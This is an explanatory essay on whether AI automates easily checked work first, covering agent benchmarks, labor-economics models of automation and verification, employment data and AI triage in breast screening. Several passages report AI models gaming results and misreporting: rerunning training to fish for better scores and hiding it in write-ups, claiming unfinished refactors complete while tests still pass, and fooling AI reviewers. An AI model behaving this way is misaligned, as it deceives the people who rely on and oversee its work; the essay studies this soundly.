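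AI agents perform worse on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The researchers' choice of tasks changed over the same period, so part of the rise may come from better delegation. Naam converted models' general benchmark scores into task lengths on METR's scale. At 80% reliability, those lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

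Checkability may not explain that whole gap, because real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in other ways. Requests are vague, the existing code is large, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Difficulty also matters, separately from how easy the work is to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's figures that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Engineers can test inference code by measuring its speed and comparing its output with a known answer, so it is checkable work that AI still often gets wrong.

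### Two tests of original research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

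Both models overstated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

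This result is less clear evidence for premise 1 than it first appears. A new training method is fairly easy to judge once it exists, because researchers can train a model with it and compare scores. The task was hard because each test used a lot of computing power and nobody could score a promising idea before trying it. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

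*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that comes with no score. Each agent was given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

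The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a different model and different supporting software, and found almost all the same problems.

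This is the clearest evidence for the predicted order, since the same agent succeeded at the checkable part of a project and failed at the rest. But there were only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Original research also takes people months and is harder for them than engineering, so part of the difference may come from difficulty and not from the lack of a check.

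### Overselling where checks are weak

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from experience that AI systems often exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a new design. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed.

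Greenblatt suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader can't tell whether a model skipped the difficult part, a model that quietly skips it scores as well as one that does the work, and better than one that tries and visibly fails. As a result, AI may learn to make its work look good faster than it learns to do good work. An organization that judges the work by how it looks would then think AI had caught up on hard-to-check tasks when it hadn't.

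The evidence is one heavy user's experience and other people's impressions. Greenblatt acknowledges using AI in unusual ways, running it unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks, and expects ordinary programmers to see much less of this behavior. People at AI companies tend to think current models are well aligned. In its published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "on essentially every dimension we can measure, the best-aligned model" the company had released. Greenblatt replies that companies improve what they measure, and that their measurements probably cover long, unsupervised and hard-to-check work poorly. Both accounts could be accurate because they describe different tasks.

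Greenblatt also forecast about a 70% chance that these exact problems would greatly diminish within a year, on tasks equally hard relative to the models' abilities, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree and a quick human review doesn't help much. The year isn't over yet, but the fished-for scores that Epoch AI found in October came from newer models than the ones Greenblatt used, which suggests that the problem had not gone away after six months.

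### Forecasting, persuasion and choosing experiments

AI has also made rapid progress in areas that people often describe as matters of judgment, such as forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of professional forecasters and AI systems on questions set by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On questions from May to August 2026, the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that.

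Forecasts are slow to score but not hard to check, because everyone can agree on what happened once the date arrives. Developers can avoid the delay by training a model on questions about past events, as long as its other training data stop before those events. A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so a fair score needs many questions, but Metaculus has plenty. The result is therefore compatible with Wei's law. It doesn't show that AI can match people on forecasts about the 2060s, which nobody can score for decades.

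Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Researchers can measure persuasion by counting the money raised or by asking people their opinion before and after a conversation. One donation proves little, since the person might have given anyway, but the average over many conversations is clear. Scoring persuasion is therefore noisy, though it takes only moderate effort. Neither measure shows whether listeners ended up with truer beliefs, which would be much harder to find out.

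AI's ability to choose experiments is a more serious challenge to the premise that AI takes over checkable work first. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited human experts on each task. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, roughly as fast as METR's time horizon.

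It is hard to judge whether a single choice of experiment was wise, because a sensible experiment can fail and a foolish one can succeed by luck. But Jaffe and Sherburn could calculate efficiency only because they could score how far each attempt got. Good choices therefore show up in a later score, and training can reward the whole sequence of choices that led to it. AI may be able to learn much of what people call research taste this way. The exception is deciding which problems deserve attention. *TasteVal* supplied the problems, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed largely because they couldn't tell when a question had a good enough answer.

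Office work shows something similar. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each producing a finished piece of work such as a document. Experienced professionals compared AI and human versions without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human work in just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the rate for the 2024 generation. This work is fuzzy because it has no answer key, yet AI was still improving fast at it. However, the graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent, and they judged how the work looked when finished, so they could easily miss an error that would surface a year later.

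### Rewards from rubrics and AI graders

Developers can also extend training to fuzzy tasks by using rubrics, which list specific criteria for one task and assign points to each. A rubric for advice to someone with a headache might give three points for asking whether the pain came on suddenly and two for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, and deduct two for suggesting a drug that the person can't take. A second AI model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. Training then works as it does with tests or an answer key. Researchers use the same approach to evaluate AI. Kirgis and colleagues mention MLR-Bench, in which AI reviewers use rubrics to grade research on 201 topics.

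A rubric makes scoring fast, cheap and fairly consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the criteria are correct. If doctors disagree about which symptoms matter, or if the best advice is something nobody thought to list, the model still learns to satisfy the rubric. People now apply their judgment to the rubric instead of to individual answers, and one mistake in it affects every answer the AI grader scores with it.

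The evidence on AI graders is mixed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human experts later found, and they never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers assessed fairly simple work reasonably well, but that misleading write-ups could convince them, sometimes even when they were instructed to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Their ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs with cheating achieved less but looked better. An AI reviewer that is good at finding visible faults in a paper can evidently still be bad at finding concealed ones.

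Rubrics therefore weaken premise 1, because with them developers can train AI on a task without an exact check. They will probably improve AI's work wherever experts can write down most of what matters. On work such as steering a research program, where experts share the same mistaken ideas or can't write down most of what matters, the scores may improve more than the work does.

### Work that nobody can show is bad

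A skeptic could argue instead that AI takes over uncheckable work especially easily, since nobody can prove that the AI does it badly. An error in a tax calculation can lead to a penalty, but the flaws in a mediocre strategy memo may go unnoticed, because even if the strategy fails, the failure could have many other causes.

The earlier calculation supports this objection when buyers are careless. Delegating unchecked work makes sense only when (1 − p)D is less than T, but buyers act on the damage they expect to notice. If they expect never to trace a failure to the AI, they treat D as zero, and delegation looks worthwhile at any success rate. The AI's tendency to oversell makes this mistake more likely, since it confidently describes its work as thorough.

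OpenAI's researchers don't appear to behave like this, since planning makes up only a small share of their agents' output. But they are unusually well informed about what AI can do, and they run experiments that eventually expose bad ideas. According to The Rundown AI, they also complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", low-quality material produced in bulk. An office that commissions reports hardly anyone reads has much less protection. The objection is most convincing for work with low stakes or distant consequences, and least convincing where someone would have to answer for a failure, such as a doctor who signs off on a diagnosis.

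If the skeptic is right, premise 1 is still true of what AI does well but partly false of what people delegate. This would be worse for oversight than the original argument suggests, because people would be handing over hard-to-check work before AI was good at it, with no way to notice that it wasn't.

### How fast the gap is closing

The prediction that AI takes over checkable work first holds best at the extremes. AI is much better at writing code that has to pass tests than at deciding whether a research question has a satisfactory answer. Between these extremes, the order is less consistent. Household robots lag although their work is easy to check, complex inference code remains hard although engineers can test it, and forecasting has caught up although its answers arrive late. AI seems to take over work that is merely slow, noisy or expensive to score fairly soon after easily checked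 work, because developers can find past cases, average over many attempts or pay for the computing power.

Models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing evaluations in about a year. METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year at its current rate, so even a one-year lag means a large difference in ability at any given moment. But a lag that short also means that a particular kind of judgment may not be left to people for long. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 reports that AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects. OpenAI's researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that the human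 advantage in ideas would last.

Nobody can measure well how far AI lags on the work that is hardest to check, because the only scores come from human judges whose accuracy is in doubt. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An AI system could learn to judge research directions as well as the best human judges, or only learn to impress them, and the ratings might look the same in both cases for some years.

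## Which work is left to people: models from labor economics

When employers decide whether to give a task to an AI system, they consider whether it can do the task, what it costs, what checking its work would cost, and how the task fits into somebody's job. Labor economists have modeled such choices for decades, and their models differ on what kind of work remains for people.

### From routine to measurable work

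Most of these models treat a job as a bundle of tasks and distinguish those a machine can take over from the rest. In 2003, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane divided tasks into routine and non-routine. A routine task, such as adding up a payroll, follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down, so computers took over many of these tasks. The workers who did them often earned mid-range wages. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) describes this as the standard explanation for why middle-wage work in the United States lost ground to low- and high-wage work.

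Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose dividing work into measurable and non-measurable rather than routine and non-routine. A task is measurable if someone can reduce success at it to a metric, however complex or prestigious the task is. Proving a theorem was safe from computers under the old division because it is non-routine, but it is exposed under the new one because it is measurable. AI can also make more work measurable by turning things that nobody used to record, such as the content of thousands of phone calls, into data, some of which become new metrics.

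Measurable work is a slightly narrower category than checkable work, because a machine has to be able to read the result.

### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for every task. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H is the amount of information the task requires, which is high for business strategy and low for data entry. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is a company's private knowledge, such as records of unusual cases. If computing power doubles, the cost halves.

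The second is the cost of finding out whether the result is right:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's experience. The delay ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole delay, even though the check itself might take an hour, because the checker remains answerable for any undiscovered error until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced person can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. But experienced people are paid more, and if their pay rises faster than their experience, hiring more experienced checkers makes each check more expensive.

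Two thresholds determine what happens. An employer uses AI when automating a task costs less than the wage, w. Checking is affordable when it costs less than a budget, B, which is the most that anyone will pay to check that task. Stricter liability law would raise B, because mistakes would then cost the employer more. Together the thresholds produce four zones:

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs B or more |
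|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work unchecked |
| **AI costs the wage or more** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can check | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that nobody can affordably check |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. This measure can mislead because it can be zero even when some of AI's work goes unchecked. For example, if AI can affordably do 50% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, but only 30% are in both groups, the gap is zero and AI does 20% of all tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and they give a separate formula for the unchecked share, which is the quantity that matters for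 oversight.

Suppose a retailer pays its planners a wage of 100, has a checking budget of 60, and employs checkers whose experience is 10, all in arbitrary units. Planning a season's stock has a feedback delay of 5 months, so checking the plan costs 100 × 5/10 = 50. Choosing the site of a new store has a delay of 24 months, so checking that costs 240. Then computing power doubles:

| | Cost to automate | Cost to check | Who does the work |
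|---|---|---|---|
| Stock plan, at first | 80 | 50 | AI, with a human check |
| Stock plan, once computing power doubles | 40 | 50 | AI, with a human check |
| Stock plan, once experience falls to 8 | 40 | 62.5 | AI, unchecked |
| Store site, at first | 150 | 240 | People |
| Store site, once computing power doubles | 75 | 240 | AI, unchecked |

Cheaper computing moves the choice of site directly from people to unchecked AI. It pushes the stock plan out of the safe zone only indirectly, by reducing planners' experience, because computing power doesn't appear in the formula for checking. In the simpler version of the model, experience settles at the share of time people spend practicing, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If planners spend half their time on work that keeps them in practice and experience fades by 5% per period, it settles at 0.5/0.05 = 10. If AI takes over some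 of that work and practice falls to 40% of their time, experience eventually falls to 8, and checking the plan no longer fits the budget.

The retailer could bring the stock plan back into the safe zone by raising the budget above 62.5 or by shortening the delay. If it could spot a bad plan from weekly sales figures after four months instead of five, checking would cost 100 × 4/8 = 50 again.

### How much the model assumes

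The conclusion that people keep the unmeasured work is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count human checking as non-measurable only until someone can reduce it to a metric. When a check becomes measurable, as when a reviewer's habit turns into an automatic test, it "is immediately economically reclassified as execution", which machines can do. Any checking still left to people is therefore unmeasured, however much or little there is.

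This also makes the theory hard to refute. If an AI system learned to judge research agendas, a defender of the theory could reply that research agendas must have become measurable. A fair test would rate how easy tasks are to check while AI still can't do them, and later look at which ones AI had taken over.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that the gap widens. In their model, more computing power makes every task cheaper to automate but no task cheaper to check, so with enough of it AI does everything and people can check only what they could before. If AI does some of the checking, the cost of checking also falls as computing gets cheaper. They consider this possibility but add a penalty for mistakes that the AI worker and the AI checker share, and they assume that the penalty is large. Including a penalty is reasonable, since two systems trained on the same data may both accept the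 same plausible error. But its size has to be measured, and in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found.

A more basic difficulty is that the unchecked zone, which contains only work that AI does cheaply but that is too expensive to check, would be nearly empty if Wei's verifier's law held exactly. Developers could not have trained AI to do hard-to-check tasks, so those tasks would be expensive to automate and would stay with people. The zone would contain more work if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks, or if developers had checks that users lack. For example, a developer can train a forecasting system on past events, but a company that uses its forecast for next year has to wait to find out whether it was right.

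In the model, only the checked share of AI labor adds to the economy's output. Unchecked work also consumes resources to the extent that the AI's behavior has drifted from what people intended. This seems too harsh, because restaurants would still benefit if an AI system correctly translated a thousand menus and nobody checked them. Whether unchecked work is worthwhile depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does, but the model accounts for the failure rate only through its general measure of drift.

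Catalini and colleagues cite some precedents for the harm that unchecked automation can do, and some support their model better than others. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and to a large sale, and US stock markets stopped working normally within minutes. Everyone could see the failure almost at once, so a long feedback delay was not the problem. Zillow's home-buying business, which collapsed in 2021, fits the model better. Its pricing software systematically overvalued homes, and the company took on more and more risk before the losses were clear.

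In *Import AI 447* (March 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the paper "fun" but asked whether it was "theory slop". Clark felt "the distinct texture of AI-generated content" at various points, especially in the economic theory, which seemed more for show than to support the argument. A couple of people Clark spoke to agreed, but Clark said there was no real way to know. The paper's acknowledgments thank four chatbots for "scalable execution" and credit the human authors with "intent and verification".

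Clark's complaint about the role of the equations is partly justified, though who wrote them doesn't affect whether they are right. Comparing two costs with two thresholds is useful by itself, because an employer could estimate all four numbers for a real task. The equations for how experience and alignment change over time add much less. Their proofs are short and follow from the assumptions, but Catalini and colleagues plot the equations using illustrative values, so the curves can't show how fast checking would deteriorate or whether it would at all.

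### How skilled the remaining work is

An older theory starts from experts' limited time. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), Garicano considers a firm in which problems keep coming up and finding the person who can solve each one is costly. It makes sense for production workers to learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists, because teaching everyone everything would be far more expensive.

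Suppose each worker meets one problem a day, solves 80% of them, and asks an expert about the rest. If each question takes the expert a tenth of a day, one expert can answer ten questions a day and support 50 workers. If AI agents replace the workers and each solves 95% of its problems, the same expert can support 200 agents. The expert still answers ten questions a day, but they now come from the hardest 5% of problems instead of the hardest 20%. This theory predicts that people will handle exceptions and that each person will be responsible for far more output. Some evidence links knowledge to team size. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a study of US law firms in which more knowledgeable managers led larger teams.

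Exceptional problems can be easy to check. A plumber called out for a rare type of leak can see whether it has stopped. If AI passes mostly these problems up to people, the remaining work will be difficult but still provide good feedback, contrary to premise 2. The theory also assumes that whoever meets a problem knows when they can't solve it, so it doesn't cover cases where an AI agent is confident and wrong.

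In Garicano's hierarchy, the more expert people remain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation can have the opposite effect, depending on which of a job's tasks it removes. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If those are the inexpert tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so wages rise, and employment stays flat or falls because fewer people qualify. If they are the expert tasks, less expert workers can enter, so employment rises and wages stay flat or fall.

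Taxi driving is an example of the second case. Thompson told MIT Sloan that drivers once relied on a deep knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, which led to lower wages but many more drivers. Across more than 300 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages and employment moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The theory also explains the old puzzle of why automating routine tasks lowered employment in occupations with many such tasks but often raised their wages. The data end before generative AI, so they support the general mechanism but don't show which tasks AI is removing.

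AI now takes over some expert work that is easy to check, such as writing formal proofs. The remaining tasks may then look undemanding, and employers may fill the job with less expert people. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that judging AI's work where there is no bounded check takes the full competence needed to do the work, so hiring less expert people would be a mistake if the job included such judging. Premise 2 concerns only the mix of tasks, but Autor and Thompson's theory adds the possibility that the people who do the hard-to-check tasks will be less qualified than their predecessors.

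### How tasks in one job affect each other

In the models so far, whether a person or a machine does a task depends only on that task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that it also depends on the neighboring tasks. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, the data scientist checks only the report, and nobody checks the data or the analysis separately.

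Some invented numbers show why an employer would want this. Suppose any check takes one hour and catches every failure, and AI tries again whenever it fails. AI succeeds at the analysis 95% of the time and at the report 90% of the time, and a person can do the analysis in 0.9 hours. If AI does only the analysis, checking it takes about 1.05 hours on average, so it is faster for the person to do it. But if AI is already writing the report, doing the analysis by hand and checking the report takes 0.9 + 1/0.9, or about 2.0 hours. Letting AI do both and checking only the report takes 1/(0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.2 hours, so the analysis goes to AI even though a person was the better choice for that step alone.

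Demirer and colleagues find this pattern in records of how people use AI. Steps done by AI are next to each other much more often than they would be by chance, and the same type of step is more likely to be done by AI when the steps around it are too. A language model supplied the order of steps in one of their two datasets, but the other used sequences documented by practitioners, and the results were similar.

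If people delegate in this way, AI takes some hard-to-check steps because of where they are in the sequence, so the work left to people is not simply whatever is hardest to check. This is safe only if the last check reveals mistakes in the earlier steps. A reader may well notice that a report's conclusion doesn't follow from its charts, but is much less likely to notice that the AI fetched last year's data. Demirer and colleagues also point out that a firm with long chains might hire a single worker, possibly less skilled than before, to verify the final output.

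Workers also have to divide their effort among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. If a call center pays a bonus for each call answered, employees will answer more calls and spend less time reporting the faults that cause many of the calls. The employer may therefore do better by paying a fixed wage, even though the call count is accurate and objective. Alternatively, the employer can put the measured tasks in one job and the unmeasured tasks in another. AI is already changing how workers divide their effort. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's reports of employees who secretly use AI to increase their measured output.

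This theory makes a more hopeful prediction than the others. If AI answers the calls, the remaining employees no longer have a task their employer counts to distract them from the work it doesn't count, and they may do that work better. But the benefit disappears if their new job is to approve the AI's answers, because an employer can easily count approvals but can't easily measure how carefully someone made them. A bonus for approving more answers would lead people to check each one less carefully. How well people oversee AI would then depend partly on how employers pay them, even if their skill didn't change.

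### What employment data show

Testing these theories requires measuring what people do at work. O*NET, a US government database, describes the individual tasks in each occupation. Gan used a language model to score all 19,265 task descriptions from 0 (pure checking) to 100 (pure doing), without showing it the occupation's title. A separate round of scoring covered whether current AI could do each task to a professional standard.

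Four people also scored a random sample of 200 statements. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average, and predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person's scores did. But two people scoring the same statement differed by about 24 points on average, so the distinction between doing and checking is far from clear.

The white-collar occupations in which AI could do more of the tasks tended to involve more checking, though the correlation was modest (−0.35). Financial examiners and credit analysts, for example, mainly make judgments, and AI can already do much of their work. So the common view that AI will produce the work and people will evaluate it doesn't follow from what AI can do. If that happens, it will be because employers or customers want a person to make the judgment, or because the law requires it.

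Employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations with a higher share of doing. When that share was ten percentage points higher, annual growth was about 0.9 percentage points lower in 2012–2016, and about 1.4 points lower in both 2016–2019 and 2022–2025. The pattern existed long before generative AI, so AI can't have started it. Gan found no break after 2022, but the test could detect only a change nearly as large as the pattern itself, so AI could still have strengthened it somewhat.

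Most of the difference is also between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and management, which differ in many other ways, including how easily the work can move abroad. When Gan compared occupations within the same group, the estimate for 2019–2025 shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Gan then compared the same occupation across industries that had used AI to different degrees before 2022. By one measure, doing-heavy occupations shrank faster in industries with more AI, but only in 2022–2025. The estimate for the years before 2019 was similar, though not statistically significant, and the 2022–2025 effect disappeared once Gan accounted for the industries' use of specialized software.

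In Gan's data, occupations with more doing had slower employment growth but faster growth in average wages. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts this combination when automation removes inexpert tasks. It could also arise if the lowest-paid workers left first, which would raise the average without anyone getting a raise. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Gan also tested whether younger workers in these occupations had fared worse than older ones since 2022, and found no effect. The test used a US household survey to compare the share of the labor force that had a job among people aged 22 to 30 and people aged 35 to 64. It could have detected a difference of about 0.8 percentage points. But someone who hoped to become a programmer and took a job in a café counts as an employed café worker, so the test can't show whether companies have stopped hiring beginners, as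 some studies of payrolls and résumés suggest.

These results are weak evidence for or against premise 2. They show that jobs with more checking have been growing relative to others for over a decade, but Gan's scale doesn't measure whether the growing work is itself hard to check. For example, a proofreader's work is almost all checking, yet a second proofreader can quickly confirm a missed comma.

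### People, unchecked machines or nobody

Premise 2 is about the work people still do or oversee, but hard-to-check work that AI makes more tempting to delegate won't necessarily stay with them. People may keep doing it, machines may do it unchecked, or it may no longer get done.

Economists disagree about whether people or unchecked machines will do the work that has no objective measure of success. Catalini and colleagues report that Acemoglu, in a 2025 paper, expects such tasks to resist automation strongly because AI has nothing to learn from, which would leave them to people. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into using AI for these tasks anyway. The disagreement depends on whether AI can become good enough, or merely look good enough, at work that nobody can score. AI's recent progress at choosing experiments and doing office work counts against Acemoglu's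 position, though researchers could score the results in both cases.

Gan's model assumes that people keep a fixed share of the checking, because customers and courts want someone to be responsible. In some places, such as the large AI conference ICLR, people have kept all of it. ICLR received 1,565 papers for review in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026, while the number of reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper has had about four reviews since 2021. The conference managed this partly by requiring, from 2025, that every paper have an author registered as a reviewer. Reviewers may have become less thorough, since the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' stated confidence fell slightly between 2019 and 2026.

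Software companies are an example of the unchecked case. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray describes people trying to review AI-written code line by line while systems produce more than anyone can realistically audit, and adds, "Often, the code ships anyway." Hard-to-check work has passed from people to AI here without anyone deciding that it should.

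The model assigns every task to either a person or a machine, so none of its four zones covers work that nobody does. Yet work may often go undone, because people do a lot of hard-to-check work as a by-product of checkable work. For example, a clerk who types in invoices may notice that one supplier has quietly doubled its prices. If AI takes over the invoices, it may enter every figure correctly while the price increase goes unnoticed, because nobody asked it to look for such changes.

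Work that nobody does also affects the numbers in premise 2. In the earlier example of a 100-hour job, people were left with 50 hours of work, 35 of them hard to check. Suppose 15 of those 35 hours were by-product work that nobody now does. People are then left with 35 hours, of which 20 (57%) are hard to check. The hard-to-check share has still risen from 40%, as the premise predicts, but people now do 20 hours of hard-to-check work instead of the original 40.

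Employment statistics can't show how often this happens, because they record fewer hours of human work whether a machine has taken over a task or nobody does it anymore. To find out, a researcher would have to list everything people in a job did before AI arrived, including what they did only in passing, and then trace what happened to each task.

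## What happens when machines take the easy cases and people get the rest

Triage can leave people with only the harder cases. For example, an insurer might let software approve routine claims and send the rest to an examiner. Even if the examiner judges each claim as before, the harder mix of claims changes how accurate they look and how often they learn they were wrong. It may also change how well they judge.

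### A reviewer with 1,000 cases

Suppose a reviewer judges 800 easy cases with 98% accuracy and 200 hard ones with 75% accuracy. That makes 784 + 150 = 934 correct judgments, or 93.4%. A machine then takes over the easy cases and gets 99% of them right:

| | Reviewer judges everything | Machine takes the easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy cases | 784 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Correct on hard cases | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
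| Combined accuracy | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| Reviewer's own accuracy | 93.4% | 75% |
| Reviewer's judgments with a known outcome | 740 | 20 |

The combined result improves slightly, but the reviewer's measured accuracy falls by about 18 points with no loss of skill. A manager comparing the reviewer's scores before and after could easily conclude that working with AI had made the reviewer careless. Testing whether automation erodes skill therefore requires comparing performance on equally hard cases.

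The last row assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes known for 90% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. The reviewer used to learn the outcome of 740 judgments (720 easy and 20 hard) and now learns the outcome of only the 20 hard ones. If 15 of those 20 are correct, the reviewer's true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. Measuring it to within five percentage points would take nearly 300 known outcomes, and therefore more than 14,000 incoming cases.

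A reviewer who was 93% confident on average used to be well calibrated, but is now about 18 points overconfident if that confidence hasn't changed. Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions anyway, but here the change in the mix of cases is enough to cause overconfidence. The reviewer's record could make this worse. The reviewer was right in about 721 of the 740 cases with known outcomes, or 97%, because nearly all of those cases were easy. Someone who expected the same accuracy on the remaining cases would be about 22 points overconfident.

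All these figures assume that the reviewer judges hard cases equally well with and without the easy ones. If accuracy on the hard cases dropped below 71%, combined accuracy would be lower than before the machine took the easy cases. If the reviewer used the time saved to study the hard cases more closely and reached 80% accuracy on them, combined accuracy would rise to 95.2%. Whether triage helps can therefore depend on how it affects people's judgment of the cases they still see.

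### Triage in breast screening

Researchers have tested triage on a large scale in breast screening. Radiologists check mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer and recall women with suspicious images for further tests. In most European programs, two radiologists read each woman's images. More than 99% of screening exams show no cancer, so a machine that reliably recognized normal images could save radiologists a great deal of work.

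The main studies used AI in different ways. Each figure below compares screening with AI to screening without it:

| Study | Design | Cancers found | Women recalled | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Observational | 6.7 per 1,000 women instead of 5.7 | 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3 | People still read every exam |
| PRAIM, simulation | Nobody reads the exams that AI tags as normal | 16.7% more (simulated) | 15.0% fewer (simulated) | 56.7% of exams unread (simulated) |
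| GEMINI, UK | Live extra check plus simulated triage | 10.4% more (live check) | 0.8% fewer (partly simulated) | Up to 31% fewer readings (partly simulated) |
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomized trial | 29% more | 2.2% instead of 2.0% (interim result) | 44% fewer readings |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Before and after | 8.2 per 1,000 instead of 7.0 | 24.6 per 1,000 instead of 30.9 | 33.5% fewer readings |

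*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women. The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they were about to clear an exam it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each exam, and they used it more often for exams it tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but an observational study can't rule out other differences between the exams read with AI and those read without it.

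Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on exams with no tag, and 99 seconds on exams that set off the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI, so radiologists may have hurried through the exams tagged normal because of the tag, or those exams may have been easier to read.

The simulation estimated that detection would have stayed well above the level without AI even if nobody had read the exams with a normal tag. Among the 154,891 normal-tagged exams in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Leaving those exams unread would have meant missing 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers and sparing nearly 1,900 women a needless recall. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, although a second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Much of the gain in detection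 therefore seems to come from AI alerts on exams that radiologists were about to clear, and not from taking easy cases away.

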